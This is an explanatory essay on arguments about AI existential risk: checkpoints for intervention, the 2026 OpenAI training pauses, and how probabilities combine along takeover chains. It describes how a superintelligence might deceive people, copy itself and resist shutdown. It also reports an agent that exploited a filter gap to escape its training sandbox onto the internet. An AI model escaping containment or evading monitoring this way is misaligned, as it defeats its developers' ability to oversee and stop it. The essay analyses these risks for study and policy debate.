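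The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different kind of gradual catastrophe. She contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock. In her scenario, manipulation erodes trust, automation destabilizes the economy, and insecure software leaves vital services open to attack. A shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack, then sets off one failure after another until the damage is irreversible.

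Kulveit's account ends with institutions that work smoothly without regard for people, whereas Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse. The slide she describes is also easier to stop, because reducing any of the harms makes society a little more resilient. For example, a government that improves the security of its power grid lowers the risk whether or not people agree about superintelligence.

Kasirzadeh's position is close to that of some critics. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely and should not be a global priority. They want governments to concentrate on surveillance, manipulation, job losses and the military misuse of AI, which they think would also help prevent the more distant dangers. If Kasirzadeh is right, those present harms are part of the path to an existential catastrophe,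 and she and these critics disagree mostly about what to call them.

### A slope from AI regulation to tyranny

Opponents of AI regulation also make slippery-slope arguments. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of technological catastrophe could lead to a tyrannical world government. He said the Antichrist might come to power in this way, by promising peace and safety to people frightened of AI, nuclear war or climate change.

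Without the theology, the argument begins with a set of international rules on advanced AI. Because a dangerous system could be built anywhere, the rules have to apply everywhere, and some body has to enforce them. That body would need to know who owns powerful chips and what they are doing with them. Frightened people might let it extend its powers after each scare, and a body strong enough to overrule every government would be difficult to remove. The last step is a worldwide dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

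Thiel's argument has some basis. A register of computer chips would make later confiscation easier, just as a register of guns would. The idea that a dangerous technology might require drastic global policing also predates his argument. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if some future technology made it easy for small groups to destroy civilization, preventing this might take extremely intrusive surveillance and effective global governance.

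The record of other technologies gives less support to the later stages. Inspectors have monitored civilian nuclear programmes for decades, and treaties restrict chemical and biological weapons, but this has not led to a world government. If anything, these arrangements have been too weak. Countries have refused inspections, broken promises and withdrawn from treaties. AI could be different if dangerous systems became cheap enough to run on ordinary computers, because enforcement would then mean watching far more people. But the slide could be stopped before that, for example by limiting the rules to the largest data centres or requiring governments to renew them every few years.

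Richards and colleagues make a milder argument in the same direction. They ask why we wouldn't bomb data centres and outlaw the chips if we really believed superintelligence was a plausible extinction threat. Even a moderate version of the worry might lead to controls like those on nuclear weapons, and they suspect that most AI researchers want neither. This shows that some responses to the risk would be extreme, but not that the risk is small, because a danger can be real even when people dislike the remedies.

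Anyone who dismisses the AI argument merely for being a slippery slope would have to dismiss Thiel's for the same reason.

### The checkpoints argument

Many critics think people could easily stop the slide towards a takeover. In Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, this becomes the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, a checkpoint being a point on the way to catastrophe at which people could notice the danger and stop. Their reconstruction has three premises:

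1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the superintelligence at all, giving up control of the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it became a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent the danger or reduce it.

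The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making good decisions at these points. The argument is meant to hold even if superintelligence is possible and its goals might conflict with ours, so it doesn't depend on the first-step objection.

Steven Pinker writes in *Enlightenment Now* that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, and that the way to deal with it is "straightforward: don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, focused on the last point at which people could intervene. He asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to wipe them out, and then turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he was thinking more of malicious people than of a rogue superintelligence.

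Richards and colleagues make the fullest case for the checkpoints in between. They note that species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and they argue that AI cannot do any of these by itself. People supply its energy, chips and buildings. Richards and colleagues write that "data centers do not build themselves." A superintelligence would presumably see that it needed us and try to keep us alive, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen.

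They accept that this could change if machines took over mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation and everything else that keeps a data centre running. But that would take a long time, partly because robots are improving more slowly than software, and people could reconsider at each major step. An AI could also kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but a government would first have to build autonomous versions of such weapons, and everyone should try to prevent that.

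Agar is hopeful because he expects agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out in the world, to grow gradually. IBM's computer Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines with goals of their own to be clumsy at achieving them. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and fix it. If a medical AI decides to give people cancer, someone will probably become suspicious when it starts recommending cigarettes and sunbeds. Developers would get many "do overs" before any machine became competent enough to be truly dangerous, and well-behaved AIs could help restrain the others.

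He admits that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. But he considers this the same kind of problem as making a longer-lasting car battery, one we haven't solved but can reasonably expect to, because the field is already moving towards a solution.

### Stopping before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues think the argument overestimates people's chances of stopping the slide, especially once a superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system would be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it and exploit unknown flaws in software, so nobody would have to hand it resources or weapons. It would expect people to try to switch it off, and could prepare by copying itself to other computers or by making itself so essential to power grids and banks that a shutdown would do terrible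 damage.

This is a strong reply to Schmidt, who assumed that the AI would wait for someone to reach the switch. It is weaker against Richards and colleagues, because stealing money and passwords does not produce a factory that makes advanced chips without human workers. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligence might persuade people to build one. Their answer is to teach the public to recognize manipulation, as we now teach people to spot phishing emails, but this seems inadequate against a system that is by definition far more persuasive than any human fraudster. Their argument does establish that an AI would have a reason to keep some people alive for as long as it needed them, but not after that.

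Agar would object that the reply proves less than it seems to. He distinguishes the claim that we could do little if a superintelligence wanted to destroy us from the claim that AI research is likely to produce one that wants to. Stories about an AI outwitting its guards support only the first claim. He thinks developers can prevent the second from coming true while their systems are still clumsy, before a superintelligence exists.

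Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints more promising but see two difficulties. People would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and enough of them would have to agree not to build it. Recognizing the danger is hard because new models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and because researchers still understand little about how the models work. Methods for studying the models' inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreeing is hard because a company that expects large profits has a reason to play down the danger.

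Part of Agar's case has also become less convincing since 2016. He imagined that programmers would rewrite any "offending lines of code," but today's leading models are trained on data, and usually no line contains the fault. Developers can retrain a model that behaves badly, but they may not know whether they have removed the bad tendency or only taught the model not to show it. The clumsy stage he described may also be uneven, since a model can be hopeless at making coffee in a strange kitchen but very good at breaking into computers.

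Swoboda and colleagues' main evidence that companies will not cooperate is the response to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading laboratory joined the pause. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published the letter, and it employs Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the article by Richards and colleagues, is a vice president at Google. Readers should know about both affiliations, but they are not evidence of whose argument is better.

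Swoboda and colleagues draw a large conclusion from the letter's failure. They reason that if laboratories could not agree to pause when the profits from AI were still limited, we have no good reason to expect them to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest. The failure is evidence for this, and they might be right. But in 2023 the danger was mostly hypothetical, and a company might respond differently to an incident on its own computers.

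A more basic weakness of the checkpoints argument is that it treats people's ability to stop as reassurance that they will. Alice can refuse the heroin, but her father is still right to worry. Most people who warn about AI agree that humanity has a choice, or they would have little reason to warn anyone. Pinker's "don't build one" is also the main recommendation of Yudkowsky and Soares, but they offer it as an emergency measure rather than a reason to relax, because they disagree with him about whether anyone will follow it.

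### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several developers reached something like a checkpoint, and their behaviour gives some evidence about the disagreement.

OpenAI first paused some of its work in the summer. After its models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped using its leading models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. It also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to cross the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced these pauses on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

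The company reported that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored. So a leading developer will sometimes give up time and money for safety without a government order. The company also acted on the possibility that Astra was dangerous, without waiting for proof. Both facts count against the gloomiest reading of the 2023 letter.

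But the pause was narrow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compares OpenAI with Anthropic and says that "neither is stopping." Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that so many people were using it that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI had paused to make its next steps safer, without deciding against taking them.

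The August announcement also shows how much stopping an AI system depends on noticing trouble. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected worrying activity. If they could not rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they were supposed to pause the work. Up to an hour might therefore pass before anybody intervened, which is a long time for a fast system with access to a network. Part of the monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

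Just over a month later, on 20 September, an agent got past the new defences while practising web searches in a training run that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach the public internet and a chatbot service there. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its argument for the safety of the run had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet." According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch also failed.

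OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

This time the company changed its procedures more thoroughly. While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document a leading model's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make one as rigorous. On 23 October Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that such models would no longer have internet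 access during training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

This is close to what Agar predicted. An AI system misbehaved, people noticed, and they got a do-over. An optimist like Agar can point out that nobody died and the safeguards improved. A pessimist can answer that OpenAI had already tightened its network controls in August, and an agent still found a hole its engineers had missed. Fixing each hole after a model finds it works only while escaped models do limited harm. It would fail against a system that could stop its makers from switching it off, and we cannot tell from the incidents how many more do-overs there will be.

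Anthropic's record is evidence about whether developers will keep promises to pause. Its safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world might be less safe. In August, according to Axios, the company said that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

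Anthropic may still pause, even though it dropped its promise to do so. But the change shows that a company can remove a checkpoint as it gets closer to it. Anthropic was probably sincere when it made the promise, as was the health official in Princeton who denied that there was a slippery slope. A stopping place that depends on one company's policy will hold only if the company is willing to keep that policy when rivals are catching up.

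Both companies' behaviour suggests that competition is a larger obstacle than ignorance of the danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui reports that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI later called for common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards worked before taking AI past agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) gives the company's reasoning that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, whereas shared rules would let each one know what the others had to do. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet proposed exactly where that limit should lie or what a developer would have to do to pass.

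## How probabilities combine along a chain of steps

The complaint that the takeover argument contains a long string of ifs is partly about arithmetic. The probability of reaching the end of a chain depends on how the steps affect one another, as well as on how many there are.

### The product rule

A conjunctive argument is one whose conclusion needs every one of several claims to be true. To find the probability that they are all true, you multiply their probabilities. But every number after the first has to be a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. For three claims, the rule is:

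P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose it rains on half of all mornings and half of all afternoons. If morning and afternoon rain were unrelated, a quarter of days would have both. But rain tends to last. If 80% of wet mornings are followed by wet afternoons, then 50% × 80%, or 40%, of days have both.

Someone who gives each of the five steps in the takeover argument a 90% chance, given the earlier ones, should give the whole chain about 59%. At 80% each, the whole chain gets about 33%, so a person can find every step likely and still think the takeover story will probably not come true.

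### The conjunction fallacy

People's intuitions about combined probabilities are often wrong. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so that answer cannot be the more probable one. Rating a combination of claims as more likely than one of its parts is a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

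Professional forecasters also gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both. The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

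The wording of a question makes a large difference to how people judge combinations of events. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About two-thirds gave a higher figure for the combination. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, only about a quarter did.

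A detailed story about AI can mislead readers in the same way as the example of the invasion of Poland. "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company as it automates its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, which gives the Americans a reason to hurry. In one of the two endings, partly because of that hurry, they press on with a model that shows signs of misalignment, and an AI eventually kills almost everyone. Each added detail makes the story more coherent but less likely to happen exactly as written.

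The opposite mistake is to dismiss the risk of extinction because "AI 2027" has so many details. An AI takeover could happen without the scenario's Chinese spies, for example. The probability of one exact story is a poor estimate of the probability of its ending, because many other stories could end the same way.

### Carlsmith's six premises

To estimate the probability of the ending, it helps to use steps broad enough to cover many stories. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was by 2070.

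Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He gave each premise of the argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
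|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This scales up until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
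| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. Two of the 40% figures lower it the most. He expected that building a system that would not seek power under any circumstances would be very difficult, but thought it might be much easier to build one that behaved well in the circumstances it would actually meet. He also saw a large gap between $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the defeat of humanity, and thought people would have strong reasons to act before the damage got that far.

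Carlsmith told readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't explain in it which premises had changed. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other figures gets 9.9%.

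The 5% and 10% figures are probabilities of a permanent loss of power, not of extinction. The probability of extinction through this chain is either figure multiplied by the probability that such a loss leads to everyone's death.

In another respect, Carlsmith acknowledged, the figure is too low, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that does what they want.

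### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By the following spring Trump had survived four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

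Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, used this forecast to illustrate what he considers a common way of making almost anything look improbable. He identified three errors:

- People forget to condition on the earlier stages, or don't do it thoroughly enough. Someone who imagines Trump at the fifth stage has to imagine a candidate who has already won four times, and few people revise their opinion as much in imagination as they would if they saw it happen.
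- They overlook other routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't.
- They prefer moderate probabilities. Few people dare to write 95%, so the product falls every time somebody adds a stage.

Educated readers may be especially vulnerable to the multiple stage fallacy. Markets implied a 74% chance that Trump would get through his last two stages, or roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other. Those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that knowing about the conjunction fallacy may make multiple-stage arguments more persuasive.

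Yudkowsky's criticism does not affect the product rule. If someone splits a step with an 80% chance into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%, so that their product is still 80%. A reader who gives each part 80% gets 64%, and the drop comes entirely from how the step was split.

Carlsmith checked for this problem in an appendix. He cut his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

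Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number "much too low"; his own estimate was above 77%. Carlsmith had asked how a catastrophe might come about. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", thought people might give higher estimates if they asked instead how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

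### When one link makes the next more likely

Conditioning can matter a lot. If each of the five links has a 50% chance and none affects the others, the chance that all five hold is about 3%.

Now suppose the links share a hidden cause, such as how hard it is to control a very capable AI. Say there is a 50% chance that control is hard, in which case every link has a 90% chance of holding, and a 50% chance that control is easy, in which case every link has a 10% chance. Since we don't know which is true, each link on its own still has a 50% chance. But the chance that all five hold is 59% if control is hard and almost zero if it is easy, which averages out to about 30%.

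The product rule gives the same answer if we multiply the probabilities of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. Once the first step has happened, we are probably in a dangerous world, so we should expect the others to happen too.

| Link | Probability on its own | Probability given the earlier links |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
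| Fourth | 50% | 90% |
| Fifth | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3% if independent | 30% |

Someone who estimates each link separately and multiplies the probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly ten. These worlds are invented, and real links could also work against each other. Carlsmith thought serious accidents might lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans. In that case, an AI that did enormous damage would make the next one less likely to get any further.

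Nobody in the example faces the average risk of 30%, because people in the dangerous worlds face 59% and people in the safe ones face next to nothing. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that low-risk worlds are likelier than most people's intuitions suggest, because a single low number in the chain makes the product low. If he is right, research that tells us which kind of world we are in could be very valuable, but until we know, we still have to act on the average.

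### Whether the reply excuses any chain

Critics may suspect that calling it a fallacy to multiply the probabilities lets Yudkowsky protect any long argument from doubt, since nobody could then point out that a chain of steps is weak.

Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky called his calculation an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far likelier than the rest. He also wanted more examples of the method going wrong before anybody called it a fallacy. That seems reasonable, since Silver's forecast is only one case and things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

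Someone can label a probability "given the earlier steps" without taking those steps into account. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to develop a way of reviving people.

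The best point on the critics' side comes from Carlsmith, who notes that some events really do require many things to happen. Estimating the conclusion directly can hide those requirements, which is how people come to judge that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The critic's estimate therefore stands unless whoever accuses them of the multiple-stage fallacy can say which number is too low, which step is unnecessary, or which route is missing.

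### An estimate in reply to the book

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a stage-by-stage estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

- There is a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents.
- If they do, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment.
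- If it isn't, there is a 70% chance that better methods solve the problem.
- If those fail as well, there is a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the dangerous systems down.
- If nobody stops the AI, there is still a 20% chance that it can't defeat humanity.

For disaster, all five have to fail. The calculation is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%.

Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answered that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated the charge: "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." Harms thinks the blogger said this without really doing it, partly because he had defended his figures by taking an outside view of each step. To show where that approach can lead, Harms gave the example of someone who picks 99% as a modest-sounding chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year. Over a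 century, that implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone.

The two figures of 70% are the easiest to question. If ordinary training has failed to align a superintelligence, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods are less likely to work too. Lowering the chance that they work from 70% to 40% doubles the final risk, to 5.2%. If people who had failed twice were also less likely to respond well to a near miss, lowering that chance from 60% to 30% would raise the risk to about 9%. Neither change is extreme, but Harms would need much larger ones to get from 2.6% to the near-certainty in the book's title.

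Harms also says that the stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. The blogger estimated these separately at about 8%, on top of his 2.6%, so he thinks most of the risk comes from outside the chain.

Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen *if* anyone builds a superintelligence, so the chance that nobody does, which the blogger includes as his first stage, is no evidence against their claim. Removing that stage raises his estimate only slightly, to 2.9%, but it would make a large difference for someone who thought a worldwide ban was likely. That person could have a low p(doom) and still fully agree with the book.

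The blogger estimated the chance that everyone dies, or that humanity at least loses control of the world, at about one in forty. He called it "totally fucking insane" that a relative optimist like him would put the risk that high.

### Disjunctive arguments

In a disjunctive argument, the conclusion follows if any one of several claims is true, so extra claims make it more likely. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that this is the right way to think about AI risk. He thinks survival is a narrow target, although people kept telling him that catastrophe was the narrow target and that he seemed to expect humanity to hit it.

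His post lists many things he believes must go right. At least one leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology to a more careless group. If survival requires all of these, one failure is enough for disaster. With ten independent requirements, each 90% likely, the chance of survival would be only about 35%.

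Soares recognized that his critics could in turn accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had listed many stages on the way to survival and concluded that survival was improbable. He accepts that the requirements are correlated, because a civilization that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. In the example of the two kinds of world, if five requirements for survival each seem to have a 50% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 30%, rather than the 3% given by multiplying the separate chances.

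He remains pessimistic because he thinks the shared cause is general competence, and he rates humanity's competence low. His main evidence is the American government's response to Covid, which he says included banning private testing early in the pandemic. He put the chance of ruin above 90%. But he says adding more problems to his list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence.

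A reader called titotal objected that the list leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would win, which many people doubt. An AI might fail to do what its makers want, cause serious harm, and still lose. The two sides also disagree about whether the requirements are necessary. Soares concedes that some could substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run company.

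A single step in a chain can also hold in any of several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes this point about the claim that an AI capable of scientific research would quickly outperform people. The AI could be faster, be better at mathematics, or run on more hardware, and any one of these advantages might be enough. Doubting that it would have one particular advantage therefore does little to weaken the claim.

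But long lists can also exaggerate a risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that small overestimates build up when someone adds many routes to the same result. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. The total risk is a little under 10%. If people are reluctant to go below 5% and give each route that figure, the total comes out at about 40%. Someone could make disaster look likely by listing more routes, just as a sceptic could make it look unlikely by listing more stages.

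### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, but they reach a very different structure. They begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, one of these has to be false. The three philosophers describe four ways that could happen:

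1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that does want to destroy us.

Each story has its own difficulty. Companies are spending huge sums to overcome the scientific barriers. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country has something to gain from breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist people's plans to control them. Safety mechanisms would have to become more reliable as the systems they guard against became more powerful.

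Soares thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive, while Cappelen and colleagues think any one of their four survival stories is enough. On their view, doom is conjunctive again, because all four stories have to fail. If each story has a 50% chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance gets a risk of 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Their chances for each story differ by a factor of nine, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

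The authors think such optimism is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that a scientific barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the risk below 5%, you must also be more than 75% sure that, if both fail, good goals or reliable oversight will save us. Their definition of "doom" also includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as well as extinction, and it covers the next few thousand years.

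The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but the framing shifts the burden of proof. A critic can no longer just call the story of destruction speculative, because stories of survival are speculative too. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that the approach assumes powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for something to save us.

Whether that is a fair starting point depends on the second premise. Rory Svarc objects that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with people. They reply, among other things, that people may be unable to deter systems vastly more powerful than they are. That reply doesn't show that a conflict will start. Someone who finds Svarc's objection convincing can still use the four-story framework by giving the story about AI's goals a high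 probability.

### How small a risk people may ignore

Even 2.6% seems too high to ignore when everyone's life is at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) offers the general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centres that study existential risks, was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of these risks "fearmongering."

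Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Hardly any estimate of AI risk is close to being that low. Five independent links with only a 10% chance each give a risk of one in 100,000, which is a hundred times Price's limit. A sceptic would have to give each link a chance of about 4% to reach the limit. Even the optimist who gives each survival story a 90% chance arrives at a risk a thousand times the limit.

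A very small risk estimate also depends on the calculation being right. Suppose a sceptic calculates a risk of one in 10 million, but admits a 1% chance of having made a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 5%. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 2,000. Price asks whether experts who dismiss the danger have considered how likely they are to be wrong.

The philosopher Don Howard thinks reasoning of this kind can justify anything. In *Apocalyptomania*, he was responding to a 2017 speech by Elon Musk, but his objection also applies to Price. If we treat extinction as infinitely bad, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs any benefit. But every new technology carries some tiny chance of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined, so we would have to stop inventing things. Howard calls this the "apocalypse fallacy." His example is the fear some people had that the search for the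 Higgs boson at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He was happy for physicists to do more calculations, but he didn't think they should stop merely because the probability was above zero.

This is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but Price doesn't need to do that. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, which we can weigh against a technology's benefits in the ordinary way. A 1% chance amounts to 80 million. The problem returns if we also count all the future generations that might otherwise have lived, because the numbers can then become so large that a tiny probability dominates again.

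Physicists also had good reason to think the CERN experiments were safe, because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Howard thought the risk was remote partly because companies were building AI for specific tasks and "no one" was trying to build a general one, but some developers now are.

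Howard also objects that estimates for events without precedent are "nothing but blind guessing." If so, Carlsmith's 5% is worthless, but so is anyone's assurance that the risk is below one in 10 million. People would have to decide what to do without a number, and Howard's own advice is to think before acting and weigh the odds as best they can.

We can use Price's limit to decide when to take a risk seriously, but not when to refuse it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. If one of them were bleeding to death, they might accept the same 1% chance, because that person would die during the wait. Delaying AI would likewise mean that some people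 die of diseases it might have helped to cure.

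## What evidence there is for each step

Anyone who multiplies probabilities along a chain needs a basis for each one. The best support for a link is that someone has observed it happen, in the world or in a test. The next best is an inference from what people have observed, and a link with neither kind of support is speculation.

### The record up to 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares the argument with what AI researchers have found. It reduces the argument to three claims: AI will improve itself in a runaway cycle, the cycle will produce a superintelligence, and the superintelligence will be lethally misaligned. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the runaway cycle in 1965, and El Louadi writes that there have been "exactly zero instances" of it in the sixty years since. El Louadi adds that no one has observed a model with its own strategic awareness, or a lethal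 misalignment that engineers could not fix.

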